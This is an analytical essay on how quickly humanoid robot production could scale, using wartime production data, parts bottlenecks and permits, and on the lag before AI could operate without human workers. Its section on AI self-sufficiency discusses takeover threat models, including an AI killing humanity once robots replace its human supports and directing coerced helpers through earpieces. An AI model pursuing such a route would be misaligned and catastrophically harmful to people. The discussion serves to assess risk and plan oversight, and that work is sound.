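The Second World War is the usual precedent for rapid factory conversion. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after several sudden increases in demand:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Time to double after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
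| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

Several of these industries doubled their output more than once a year, but only for a few years. At the rate American fighter production grew during the war, 13.3 doublings would take nine years, longer than the war lasted.

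A forum post, *How quickly could robots scale up*, suggests that converted factories could be making a billion humanoids a year within five years. One commenter thinks tenfold annual growth is plausible at first, based on the early increase in combat aircraft production, which he says later slowed to about a doubling a year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes five years if output grows tenfold each year, but 11 years if it grows 2.8 times a year, the rate Denain and Rivière found for fighter aircraft.

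Denain and Rivière made a more detailed estimate, assuming that demand for robots surged at the end of 2027 and that money was no obstacle. They thought the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. *AI 2027* has the world making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. But that total includes many kinds of robots, and a superintelligent AI manages the work, whereas Denain and Rivière assumed human managers and left out robots that build robots.

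Building factories causes part of the delay. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if the work goes quickly, and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest factories. It would also require 40,000 construction workers and up to 120,000 operators, who would be easy to find in a large economy.

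Parts are a tighter limit. Each joint of a humanoid needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, which turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. The world makes enough of the scarcest types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went to humanoids. Current servo motor production would be enough for about 4.5 million. These motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China, so export controls could stop assembly elsewhere. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase supply 10 to 30 times by 2030. Supply chains would therefore probably delay mass production by a few years rather than decades.

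Permits could slow both the factories and the use of the robots. Binder argues that regulation would not stop the expansion because some state or country would allow it and become much richer than the others. This is persuasive for factories and mines, which companies can put where the rules are favourable. It does not apply to wiring a house in a town that forbids unattended robots, because that work has to be done there. Waymo, for example, still needed permission in each place after its cars were able to drive.

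An industrial boom needs robots for mining, construction, machining and assembly. Binder notes that the speed of the boom does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Factories could therefore be full of robots while people still did much of the physical work in hospitals and homes. In that case, the lag as defined here would not be over.

### When AI could do without people

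The length of the lag also matters for human safety. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep running and increasing its population after every human had died. It would have to operate power plants, mines, chip factories and repair shops. She thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

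Cotra thinks AI would need to be self-sufficient to deliberately drive humanity extinct. An AI system that killed the people who maintain its power supply would soon stop working. In *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, once the robot economy no longer depends on people. If robots lag far behind, people have more time to discover that an AI system has dangerous goals and respond.

This protection could weaken before robots can do everything. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. She warns that if it needed only a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. They would not need rare skills if AI could direct them through earpieces. Lee agrees that a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots could do all human work cost-effectively, but he thinks it would still need tens of millions of workers.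 The jobs robots cannot finish are spread across the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces, and someone has to be at each site.

His objection also weakens Binder's reply to the bottleneck argument. Binder reasons that if people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could keep up until production had grown 20-fold. This reasoning holds only if those workers can be in the right places at the right times.

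### The sceptics' case and what would settle the dispute

Sceptics can accept that AI will soon control robots well and still expect a long lag. Lee bases his argument mainly on durability, repair costs and rare failures. A robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would be uneconomic however intelligent its control software was, whereas human bodies work for decades and repair themselves. He also cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. They are still far from common, even though they were simple boxes on wheels and needed no major breakthrough.

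Even after someone builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. This is consistent with the number of robots doubling about once a year. He also expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person carrying parts and doing the rest. If so, companies could automate rapidly and still need people for some manual work.

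Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control than by their bodies. Results since September support her on simple tabletop tasks, where the same arms became much more useful when a better model controlled them, but they don't resolve Lee's concerns about wear and repair. In the *SEAR* experiments, a robot wore through its gripper pads during practice. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment for them, for instance by fitting larger knobs.

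Several observations over the next few years would help to show who is right:

| Observation | Evidence for a short lag | Evidence for a long lag |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Each release improves real robots in unfamiliar places without new robot data | Gains remain confined to simulations and tabletops |
| Delicate contact | Robots learn to plug in cables and fit pipes within hours | Such tasks still take weeks of trials or need live help |
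| Upkeep | Robots work for months between repairs | Repair costs cancel out the savings in wages |
| Use of humanoids | Most go to paying work and replace whole jobs | Most go to research, shows and narrow tasks |
| Parts and factories | Reducer production and factory building grow severalfold in a year | Orders grow but deliveries do not |

Some of these tests have begun. On November 25, 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* introduced a benchmark in which models practise controlling a simulated humanoid and are then tested in new rooms and lighting. Playground predicts that, if progress since September continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark by late 2027, in minutes and for about $12 each. Reaching that level would be strong evidence that control is no longer the main obstacle, but it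 wouldn't show how long the robots last.

Cotra also wants someone to map the whole chain of work behind AI, from mines to power plants, and count how many people it still needs. If that number fell from tens of millions to thousands within a few years, it would be evidence against Lee's forecast, even if no robot could yet clean a stranger's bathroom.
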